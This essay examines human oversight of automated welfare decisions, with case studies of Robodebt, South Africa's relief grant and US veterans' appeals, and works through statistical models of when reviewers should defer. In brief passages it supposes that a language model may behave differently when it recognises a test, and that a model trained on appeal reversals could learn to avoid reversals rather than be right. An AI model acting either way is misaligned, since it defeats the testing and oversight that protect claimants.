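Until 5 February 2026, Britain had a version of the same article, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as a near-prohibition with narrow exceptions. Its replacement generally permits automated decisions if safeguards are in place, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The change is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the date of a disputed decision determines which version applies.

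Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Article 22C, which requires measures that let a person "obtain human intervention" but does not mention a new decision. Under the same section, a police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if it "reconsiders the decision" with meaningful human involvement. A lawyer could argue from this stronger wording that intervention must mean something less than reconsideration. That would be strange, because people would then get more when their safeguards were withheld.

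The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, takes a more generous view. Its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), requires intervention to involve a review that could change the decision. The reviewer should have the original facts, consider any new evidence from the person affected, and have authority to change the outcome. Spot checks by the organisation don't count, because the person affected must be able to start the process. The organisation has one month to respond, or three if the case is complex.

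If organisations follow this guidance, intervention comes close to deciding the case again on new evidence. But the reviewer still works for the organisation that made the decision, and the guidance sets no standard of review. A reviewer could read the claimant's lodging agreement, conclude that the system's finding is still defensible, and uphold it. Article 22C, as worded, gives people a human reviewer who can change the decision, but it does not clearly require that reviewer to decide the facts again. Whoever writes the reviewers' instructions should tell them to decide for themselves whether the claimant has a partner.

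Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is even further from a right to re-decision, because it gives the claimant no right to have an overseer look at her case. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include deciding eligibility for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

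### The argument for re-decision

The argument for giving people more than these laws clearly promise is that no human has yet weighed the evidence, the system may have lacked facts that the person could supply, and the stakes justify the cost.

The claim that nobody has weighed the evidence is often literally true. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter from the tax office was a legal "decision". Johnson and Harradine (2024) explain in *The adequacy of judicial review* that the majority held it was not, because no mental process of reaching a conclusion lay behind it. (Australian benefit law avoids the difficulty by treating a computer's decisions as an official's.) An overseer who re-decides such a case is not second-guessing anyone's judgement about that person. This is a good reason for one human to examine the case properly, but it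 doesn't justify re-deciding it a second time. It also has little force where an official studied the file before accepting a recommendation. By itself, it doesn't show that re-deciding improves accuracy, since a person can weigh the evidence and still get it wrong.

Missing facts are a better argument for human judgement, because they can leave a well-built system with the wrong answer. But they don't always require it. If the system had only an annual income and the claimant produces her payslips, the agency can enter the fortnightly figures and run the calculation again. Glenn thought the Australian system could calculate debts accurately when people managed to supply these figures. If the evidence is a letter from the claimant's sister, though, someone has to decide whether to believe it. If the agent discounted the letter the first time because it came from a relative, running the agent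 again will probably not help.

Whether a case is worth deciding again depends on the cost and how much is at stake. Of the 1,000 people who each scored 0.87 and lost their payments, about 130 have no partner and so were wrongly cut off. If deciding a case again costs £300, all 1,000 would cost £300,000, or about £2,300 for each person wrongly cut off, provided the overseer found them all. A single adult over 25 would receive that much from the basic allowance of Universal Credit in under six months, so deciding the cases again looks worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile for a single disputed payment of £40, unless the same mistake affected many other people.

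### Robodebt

Robodebt is the Australian nickname for an automated scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services piloted it in 2015 and launched it online in 2016. The scheme compared the income that people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with tax records. Where the two differed, the department asked them to explain. If they did not reply, or left gaps in their answers, the system spread the income for the whole period of employment evenly across the fortnights.

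Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging income over a year can create a debt the person doesn't owe. Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. If her employer's records wrongly show her working all year, the system spreads her A$19,500 over 26 fortnights, or A$750 each. She then appears to have hidden income throughout her claim.

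Officials had used averaging before, but mostly as a last resort. Compliance officers first asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt the department stopped using those powers and left people to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier.

The department had ample warning. In December 2014, lawyers at its sister department advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) also records a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount officials calculated by hand. According to *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The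 Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide.

Two kinds of overseer examined the scheme while it was running. One was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which decided people's debts again if they appealed. Kyrou (2024), then the tribunal's president, gives the Commission's figures in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. The ratio is almost four to one, but these decisions cover only people determined enough to appeal.

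Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of those decisions in March 2017. He put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written answer did not address two of the questions. Carney set the debt aside because averaged tax data could not provide enough evidence that an overpayment had occurred.

The Ombudsman, Glenn, investigated the system as a whole and published his report the following month. He examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department) at the time of the decision. He also rejected the popular claim that the system had a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who turned out to have no debt after explaining a discrepancy, and it was similar under the old manual process.

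His own case studies are hard to reconcile with that assurance. In five of them, the department had demanded a total of A$16,211. Reassessing the debts, usually with payslips or updated income details, reduced the total to A$1,210 and cut two of the debts to zero. Complaints are not a representative sample, but these show that a debt can be "accurate on the information available" and still be far too high when the department has stopped collecting the information. Carney asked whether the evidence proved that a person owed money, while Glenn's test was closer to asking whether the program had correctly processed the information it had.

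Glenn did see much of the danger. He warned that averaging could overstate debts and recommended that the department tell people so. He asked whether it had modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and it said it had not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or attempted to, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a response to his office.

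The Royal Commission nevertheless criticised the investigation severely. His office had drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal but left it out of the published report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Commission's view that the investigation "did more harm than good", because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism. In 2019 a new Ombudsman removed another section on legality from a follow-up report, after the department's head told him that the legal position was "not uncertain".

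The tribunal was right about the debts, but it did not stop the scheme. First-level decisions were private. The department did not appeal against them because an appeal would have led to a public hearing, and in May 2018 an official advised against challenging one decision because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Commission as saying that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the tribunal. The department carried on. According to The New Daily, the manager of its appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions each, although the staff had other work. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's decision.

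An overseer reviewing only for reasonableness could also reach Carney's central conclusion, that averaged data alone could not support the finding, by applying the evidence-sufficiency test. Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato brought that kind of challenge in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government's lawyers advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. Re-decision still had advantages, because people could use it without suing the government and the tribunal could work out what they really owed.

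Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal can compel an agency to attend and must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It also has a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider in similar cases, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou is confident that these changes would together have stopped Robodebt, but he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling from the panel by offering to settle.

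### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income. It pays R370 a month, or about US$23. Regulations in 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the automated system's decision as final. The system looked for income in applicants' bank accounts and in government databases. It treated any deposit as a sign of income, as Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). A deposit might be a loan from a friend or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

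The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some of those who dropped out may have had other income, so the fall does not measure the system's mistakes. But applicants could say whether a payment was a wage or a loan, which the bank check could not determine.

In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and to social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026.

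Rejected applicants could appeal within the grant system, but only online. An appeal helps with this kind of error only if the applicant can add evidence, because an agency that merely repeats the bank check for the same month will find the same deposit and refuse the grant again. A short statement from the friend who lent the money could correct the error, provided that a person reads it.

### Cost, delay, inconsistency and error

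The most obvious objection to deciding cases again is the number of staff it would take. Before Robodebt, the Australian department found about 300,000 likely discrepancies a year and had the staff to investigate roughly 20,000 of them. It planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, more than any tribunal could have decided again.

Most people do not ask for their case to be decided again. During the department's 2015 pilot, which covered 2,600 people, 45 appealed. When the department wrote up the results, officials had finished eight of the appeals and changed the outcome in seven, mostly to fix slight miscalculations. Deciding cases again on request is therefore manageable, but partly because many people with good cases never ask. Glenn describes a woman who received her debt notice a few days before giving birth and could not start dealing with it for five weeks, by which time the debt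 was with a collection agency.

Delay can do harm even if the overseer gets the answer right. Another woman in Glenn's report was still disputing a debt of A$5,874.53 when debt collectors told her to pay it immediately. The department later reduced the debt to zero. It has since agreed to pause recovery during an internal review. As a general rule, an agency that needs months to decide again should not collect in the meantime. This rule is harder to apply when the decision is to stop a benefit, because an agency that keeps paying may have to recover the money if the claimant loses.

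Fresh decisions can also be inconsistent. Some tribunal members accepted averaging and others rejected it, although they were looking at the same method. A program would have treated everyone alike, but in this case it would have applied an unlawful method to all of them. The disagreement did damage because the department cited it as a reason to ignore the majority. Re-decision needs a way to settle a recurring question once, such as the new Australian panel.

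The most serious objection is that the overseer may be less accurate than the machine. If an overseer who is right 85% of the time re-decides all 1,000 cases from the same files, about 150 people will get the wrong decision, compared with 130 before. This is a strong argument against having people redo the machine's work without new evidence. It is much weaker when the claimant brings new evidence, because the overseer then has information that the machine lacked.

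### Re-deciding a random sample

Appeals only cover the cases of people who complain. Glenn suggested that the department test a "sizeable sample" of its debts, including those of people who had never replied. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended a clear way for individuals to seek review and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Two American programmes have combined these ideas for decades by choosing cases at random and deciding them again.

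In unemployment insurance, each state draws a sample of payments every week. Investigators contact the claimant, former employers and others, establish the facts and work out what the state should have paid. Most states investigate at least 480 payments a year and the ten smallest at least 360, for a national total of roughly 24,000. By the resulting estimates, improper payments have exceeded 10% of benefits in most years since 2010. States also re-decide separate samples of refused claims, without which an agency could lower its measured error rate by refusing more claims.

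The food assistance program SNAP has a similar system. State reviewers examine the case file, interview the household and check the details with employers, landlords and others. A state with at least 60,000 participating households must normally review 2,400 cases a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to use the smaller sample as grounds for disputing the results. Federal reviewers then re-decide some of the same cases. For the 2024 fiscal year, the national payment error rate was 10.93%, made up of 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. The rate adds the two together, so paying one family $100 too much and another $100 too little counts as $200 of error. It excludes mistakes below a threshold, which was $56 that year.

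Caseworkers made many of these decisions with ordinary software, but the method does not depend on who or what decided. If investigators had obtained payroll records for 1,000 randomly chosen Robodebt cases in 2016, the department would have learned how often averaging was wrong among people who never appealed. A sample helps people outside it only if the agency uses the results to find and correct their cases.

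The reviewers' independence matters as much as the size of the sample. Federal officials published no national SNAP error rate for 2015 or 2016 because they had found many states biasing their reviews to make the results look better. States could earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones. Starting in fiscal year 2028, a 2025 law will give states more reason to bias their reviews by making those with high error rates pay part of the cost of benefits. An overseer auditing an automated system should choose the cases itself and use reviewers who do not answer to the agency. It can also hide the system's answer from the reviewers, which is much easier in an audit than in an appeal.

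## When an overseer who disagrees should defer

Suppose an overseer rereads the claimant's file and concludes that the man is her lodger, but the system concluded that he is her partner. If no further evidence is available, the overseer needs to know which of them, overseer or system, is usually right when they disagree.

Let p be the probability that the system is right and q the probability that the overseer is right. Assume that their errors are independent, that each is equally accurate about couples and single people, and that half of all claimants have partners. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so the probability that the system is right in a disagreement is

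p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

If the system is 90% accurate and the overseer 80%, 1,000 cases divide like this:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right | 720 | 180 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

The overseer and the system disagree in 260 cases, and the system is right in 180 of them, or about 69%. Reversing all 260 decisions would correct 80 mistakes but introduce 180 new ones, lowering accuracy from 90% to 80%.

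Odds make the calculation easier. The system's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the overseer's are 4 to 1, so when they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the system is right. But if only one claimant in five has a partner, the starting odds of a partner are 1 to 4. Multiplying these by 9 to 4 gives 9 to 16, so a "partner" finding that the overseer disputes is right only 36% of the time. An overseer therefore needs to know both how accurate the system is and how common partners are among the people it assesses.

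### Reversing only clear mistakes

The overseer can do better by reversing selectively. Suppose that 30% of files contain nearly conclusive evidence, such as a signed lodging agreement, and that the overseer is 98% accurate on those files. (If the overseer's overall accuracy is still 80%, it must be about 72% on the rest.) The system is 90% accurate on both groups. An overseer who reverses only in the clear cases raises overall accuracy from 90% to 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 90% = 92.4%. Per 1,000 cases, the overseer corrects about 29 mistakes and introduces about 5.

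This is the statistical argument for reversing only decisions that are clearly wrong. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives a similar rule for workers who receive AI recommendations. A worker who wants to be accurate should follow the AI whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy. With a 90% accurate system, an overseer who is 75% sure that the man is a lodger should let the decision stand. Incentives can distort this choice. If an employer penalises visible reliance on the same system, and the worker minds the penalty as much as a ten-point loss of accuracy, the worker will keep any answer they are more than 80% sure of.

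Deferring to whoever is more confident can also produce less accurate decisions than either the person or the algorithm would make alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) assumes that both give calibrated probabilities, so that what they call 95% likely happens 95% of the time. It proves that a fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no can be guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate of the person and the algorithm only if it always follows the same one, except where the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities also lacks this guarantee.

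Suppose that in each of 1,000 cases the overseer is 95% sure that the claimant is single, and is right in 950. The system agrees with the overseer in 900 cases, and both are right in all of them. They disagree in the other 100, and the overseer is right in only 50 of those. The overseer's confidence was accurate on average but far too high in the disagreements, where the decision to defer matters.

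Overseers are almost never completely certain, so they can't apply the theorem's exception literally. The exception does support letting the system decide and having overseers correct obvious mistakes. To set a more practical threshold, an agency needs data on how the system's errors overlap with the overseers'. It could have overseers record their findings and confidence, then investigate a random sample of the disagreements. If overseers who were 95% sure were right in nine out of ten disagreements, the agency could safely let them reverse the system's decisions at that level of confidence.

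A disagreement can also be a reason to ask somebody else. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. If both people are 80% accurate, the AI is 90% accurate and all the errors are independent, its formula gives an accuracy of 92.8%, with the second person judging 260 cases in 1,000. I would expect lower accuracy in practice, because disputed cases tend to be hard. In this example, the arrangement is more accurate than the AI alone only if the second person is right in more than 69% of the disputed cases.

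An overseer who defers should still read the file. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that a person should treat an AI's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement. An overseer who stopped forming an independent view could not spot the clear mistakes.

### When the threshold should move

The arithmetic so far is based on both kinds of error being equally bad. But a single woman who wrongly loses her benefit may lose her home, while a department that wrongly keeps paying can often recover the money. If the system found a partner and is 69% likely to be right, an overseer who disagrees should still reverse the decision if wrongly stopping a payment is more than 2.25 times as bad as wrongly continuing it. If the system found no partner and the overseer suspects one, the same difference in harm strengthens the case for leaving the decision alone. The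 threshold for deferring should therefore depend on whether the system found a partner.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also recommends two thresholds, but for a different reason. It uses signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling how people and machines tell signal from noise. The system's answer is evidence, so a person should need less additional evidence to accept a conclusion the system has reached.

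An overseer has even less reason to reverse the system's decision when the two tend to make the same errors. The same misleading bank entry may fool both, and an overseer that is itself a language model may share many of the system's weaknesses. If the system is still right 90% of the time and the overseer 80%, but both are wrong in 80 cases out of 1,000 instead of 20, they disagree in only 140 cases, and the system is right in 120 of them, or 86%. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from under 3% to over 9%.

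The overseer should step in much more readily where the system is known to be weak. Suppose that 10% of claimants live in shared houses with several unrelated adults, and that the system gets only 60% of those cases right, although it is 90% accurate overall. An overseer with the usual 80% accuracy should decide all of those cases without waiting for a clear mistake. This would raise overall accuracy to 92%.

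In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, every radiologist outscored every algorithm on a measure of how closely predictions track the truth. A hospital could identify such cases in advance by checking whether all the algorithms report a collapse.

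The practical gain is smaller than this suggests. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 X-rays showed the condition, so the algorithms were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. When the first radiologist disagreed with the algorithms, the radiologist was right in 18 of 35 cases. The disagreement was informative, since only 28% of the group were healthy, but it was barely enough to justify overriding the algorithms if both errors were equally bad, and not enough if missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm.

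Disagreement alone is a poor guide to where human effort will help. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) compares ways of choosing which aspects of a case to refer to a person. Choosing the aspects on which the person and the AI would probably disagree most worked less well than considering both the likely disagreement and how much each aspect helped to predict the outcome. For example, an official and a system might disagree completely about how friendly two people are, but the answer might not help to distinguish couples from lodgers.

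An agency can also test whether its overseers have useful information that the system lacks. It could take claimants with similar data in the system and check whether officials can tell couples from lodgers better than chance. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) suggests that an organisation might reduce experts' power to override the algorithm if they add no such information.

### Facts that only the first decider saw

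So far, the overseer and the system have read the same file. Courts also often defer because the first decision-maker knew something the file does not show. *A Theory of Judicial Deference* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2015) models this situation. Both courts see the "global" facts, such as the wording of a contract, but only the trial court sees the "local" facts, such as how a witness came across.

In the benefit case, let x be how strongly the documents suggest a partner and y how strongly an interview does, each from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The reviewer sees only x and wants a finding of "partner" whenever x + y is at least 1. The first decider sees both x and y but may be biased, which in this model means giving too much weight to the interview. The most biased decider ignores the documents and finds a partner whenever y is above 0.5.

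Suppose x is 0.4 and the reviewer knows that the decider is as biased as possible. If the reviewer relies on the documents alone, the best finding is "no partner", which is wrong whenever y is above 0.6, or 40% of the time. Deferring is wrong only when y is between 0.5 and 0.6, or 10% of the time, so the reviewer should defer even to this decider. When x is 0.25, both options are wrong 25% of the time. Below 0.25, the reviewer should ignore the decider and find "no partner", and above 0.75, the reviewer should ignore the decider and find "partner".

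More generally, let b be the probability that the decider is biased multiplied by the severity of the bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviewer should defer when x is between b / [2(1 + b)] and 1 minus that amount. If there is a 50% chance of the most severe bias, b is 1/2 and the range runs from one-sixth to five-sixths. If the decider is certain to share the reviewer's aims, b is 0 and the reviewer should always defer.

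The range also shrinks as the local facts become less important. If the documents count four times as much as the interview, even a fully trusted decider gets discretion over only a quarter of cases. If the interview counts for nothing, the decider gets no discretion. Baker and Kornhauser use this to explain why appellate courts decide questions of law for themselves. For example, an appellate judge can tell whether a complaint alleges a sufficient injury by reading it. Baker and Kornhauser also use the model to justify *Chevron* deference, which American courts have since abandoned, but their argument about facts does not depend on that deference.

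### Does a machine have local facts?

A program that compares an address with some bank transfers has none, since the overseer can read the same entries.

Other systems are harder to classify. Baker and Kornhauser count evidence as effectively local if reading it would be too much work for the reviewer. A language-model agent might go through 3,000 pages of statements and messages that no official has time to read. But the overseer can ask for the ten pages the agent relied on, and can search the rest for the word "rent" in a few seconds. Only the agent's overall impression of the material remains local, and the overseer should not give it weight unless the agent has done well on files that people have read in full.

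A statistical model may have learned from a million past cases, more than any overseer could study. Those cases provide information about claimants in general, but no extra facts about this one. The department can share the most useful part of that information with the overseer through test results, such as the finding that 87% of people with the claimant's score have partners.

An agent that interviews claimants by telephone is most like a trial judge, because it might notice that the woman hesitated when it asked about the man. But with a recording, the overseer could hear the hesitation too. If the department deletes the recording, only the agent has access to that evidence, and applying the model mechanically would lead the overseer to defer more. An overseer should not defer for that reason, since the department could have kept the recording.

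Baker and Kornhauser also ask which cases reveal most about a decider. If x is 0.5, fair and biased deciders behave identically, because both make a "partner" finding whenever y is above 0.5. If x is 0.25, a fair decider makes that finding 25% of the time and the most biased decider makes it 50% of the time. An overseer who initially thought the decider equally likely to be either type should lower the probability that it is fair to one in three after a "partner" finding, or raise it to 60% after the opposite finding.

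A software test should include many case files that lean one way without settling the question, because a bias will show in those. In the model, biased judges sometimes rule against their own preferences to protect their reputations. An ordinary program can't do this, so its test results should be easier to interpret. A language model, however, may behave differently if it can tell a test from a real case.

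### Which decisions deserve a closer look

Most overseers can examine only some decisions closely. In *Judicial Auditing*, Spitzer and Talley (2000) distinguish two reasons for checking a lower decision-maker, which are that it may be imprecise or that it may be biased. They find that auditing for imprecision tends to be even-handed, while auditing for bias depends on which way the decision went.

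If the system makes random mistakes, and is as likely to invent a partner as to miss one, a finding of "partner" is no more suspicious than a finding of "single", and the overseer should check both at similar rates. If the system leans towards finding partners, the overseer should check the "partner" findings, but can be fairly confident in a finding of "single" because the system reached it despite that leaning.

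Cameron, Segal and Songer (2000), in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*, present a similar model of the US Supreme Court. A conservative higher court supervises a more liberal lower court, which decides whether a police search was too intrusive for the evidence to be used. If the lower court admits the evidence, the higher court never reviews the case, since a search that satisfies a liberal court will satisfy a conservative one. In their worked example, if the lower court excludes the evidence, the higher court reviews the case two-thirds of the time, unless the visible facts show a very intrusive search. Their analysis of 274 search decisions appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986 broadly supports the model.

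An overseer can measure software's leaning instead of guessing it from politics. If the system wrongly finds partners for 12% of single claimants but misses only 3% of couples, the "partner" findings deserve more attention. The overseer should still check a small random sample of the other findings to catch any update that reverses the leaning.

A second look is worthwhile only if the overseer can learn something new from it. Spitzer and Talley (2011), in *Left, Right, and Center*, suggest that a reviewing judge might add information through such things as a closer reading of the same papers, legal research, and studies that the first decider never considered. In their model, this information is most valuable to the judge with the deciding vote when that judge is undecided. Baker and Kornhauser's reviewer, by contrast, should defer when the visible facts are ambiguous, because that reviewer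 can't find out anything more. An overseer who can phone the lodger and ask about the rent should do that before considering whether to defer.

These auditing models also assume that a reviewer must hold a full rehearing before reversing anything. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* points out that the Supreme Court can reverse summarily. An overseer of software can sometimes reverse a decision with as little work. If the code treats everyone at one address as a couple, the overseer can set the decision aside without interviewing anybody.

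### Fear of reversal

The possibility of an appeal can improve decisions even when nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, explains this with a simple model. Suppose the right compensation award is £10,000, an appeal costs each side £1,000, and the adjudicator would prefer to award £6,000. The claimant will appeal any award below £9,000, because an appeal would leave her with £9,000 after costs. The adjudicator knows this and awards £9,000, which is much closer to the right amount, and no appeal takes place.

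In this basic model, the threat of appeal costs nothing to maintain. Random monitoring can also discipline adjudicators, but somebody has to pay for the checks. Appeals have an advantage over monitoring because the parties already know whether a decision has treated them badly. If adjudicators are unsure who will appeal, some appeals will happen, and their cost may outweigh the benefit.

All of this depends on an adjudicator who would rather avoid an appeal. Feess and Sarel describe the usual assumption that judges take more care because they fear reversal will harm their reputations, and note that later work has challenged it. A fixed program has no such incentive, however many of its decisions are reversed.

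In the Supreme Court model, the chance of review needed to deter a lower court from following its own preferences depends on how much the court dislikes being reversed. In the worked example, it dislikes reversal half as much as a wrong outcome, and a two-thirds chance of review is just enough. Cameron and colleagues show that as the dislike of reversal falls to zero, the necessary chance rises to 100%. A program has no dislike of reversal, so an overseer can't rely on reviewing a few of its decisions to improve the rest.

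A department that dislikes paying for appeals may still correct the code, and one correction can fix thousands of decisions. But it has to notice the pattern in the appeals and care about it, and the department behind Robodebt carried on despite losing repeatedly. If the department doesn't correct the code, an appeal helps only the person who brings it, and appeals lose much of their advantage over random checks.

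Developers could imitate the fear of reversal by training software on the results of appeals. This might work, but the model would learn to avoid reversals, which is different from learning to be right. Suppose a system wrongly stops payments to 100 tenants and 100 people in temporary accommodation. If 40 of the tenants appeal but only five of the others do, and every appeal succeeds, the training data will contain eight times as many corrections for tenants. The model may then make fewer mistakes with tenants but just as many with people in temporary accommodation.

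Shavell identifies a related problem with procedures in which only one side can appeal, and gives American social security benefits as an example. A claimant who wrongly receives money won't appeal, so appeals don't discourage mistakes in claimants' favour. If a model were trained only on reversals, its training data would include many wrongful refusals and no wrongful awards, so it could reduce its reversals to zero by approving everybody.

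The overseer's standard of review also affects the training data. If the overseer upholds every decision that a reasonable official could have made, some upheld decisions may be mistakes, and a developer who treats them all as correct will teach the model to repeat those mistakes. An overseer who reverses too freely will label correct decisions as mistakes. In the example of the 90% accurate system and the 80% accurate overseer, reversing all 260 disputed decisions would be wrong in 180 cases. Developers would do better to train on a random sample of cases in which investigators have established the facts, including cases that nobody appealed.

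## How well reviewers catch errors in practice

An overseer's accuracy helps determine when to defer, but agencies rarely measure it. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over disability compensation and other benefits, kept records that let researchers measure it on a large scale. For nearly 15 years, the Board had a team of full-time staff attorneys review a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo, and the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

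The Board picked the drafts at random, so the reviewed decisions should have fared better than the others only if the review improved them. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed the reviewed decisions about as often as the rest, and the court above the Board was just as likely to reverse them or send them back. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

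### How the Board reported 94% accuracy

For more than a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. It reported 94% for 2018, when it raised its output by 62%. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article by two of the study's authors that the Stanford research institute SIEPR republished, reports that the attorneys found defective reasons at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them.

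The first figure is stronger evidence against the 94%, because the attorneys and the court reviewed the same decisions. The second doesn't refute the 94% by itself, because people tend to appeal weak decisions.

Much of the gap comes from the standard of review. Board officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that under the current standard the attorneys must respect the judges' discretion, so they look only for "undebatable" errors (Curda, 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). An error counts only if a majority of the team and its chief agree on it. If an attorney thinks a judge's reasons are thin but a colleague could defend them, the decision is recorded as accurate.

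Reversing only clear mistakes can be a sensible rule for an overseer who is less accurate than the decider, but it is a bad way to measure accuracy because it counts every doubtful decision as correct. The rule also limited the benefit of the review. If the attorneys found errors in 6% of drafts and the judges corrected all of them, the other 94% still went out unchanged.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate the Board wanted to report. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* quotes David Ames, who once ran the quality review office and co-wrote the study. He said the Board was using some of its most talented attorneys to produce "an essentially arbitrary number".

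The GAO found similar problems in 2023. For the 2022 fiscal year, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer appeals procedure, which gave an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Meanwhile, the court sent back, in whole or in part, about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked it. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years the GAO examined, and it did not track whether judges corrected the errors in the memos.

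A returned case does not necessarily mean that the outcome was wrong. The Board objected that the court rarely reverses its decisions outright. Many cases come back because the two sides' lawyers agree that the reasons were inadequate, without a judge examining the case. But about three-quarters of the recorded grounds for returning cases concerned inadequate reasons, the same defect that the attorneys seldom found.

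The Board now has more than one official calculate the rate, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that tracks the recommendations. Since 2024, judges have also had to reply in writing to each memo, stating whether they agree and whether they are fixing the error. The page's 2024 updates still listed all four recommendations as open. The Board rejects the recommendation that it study how consistently its judges decide cases.

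### Automation bias

The Board's attorneys were checking other people's work. People who check software may also trust it too much, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. The first is following bad advice, as when an official in the benefit case accepts a wrong finding of "partner". The second is missing something that the system did not flag, such as a lodging agreement at the back of the file.

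An official who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement by itself doesn't show automation bias. A better measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from earlier medical research, is the number of cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched after seeing wrong advice.

In the best-known early experiments on algorithmic scores, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers in 2019 to make predictions about criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. The workers' predictions were less accurate than the score alone. The workers were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's, and they responded to the score differently for Black and white defendants.

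However, online workers have little reason to care about a fictional bail decision, and many earn more by working quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed a wrong AI recommendation an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

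Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways, but the experiment resembles an official's first weeks with a system that is usually right.

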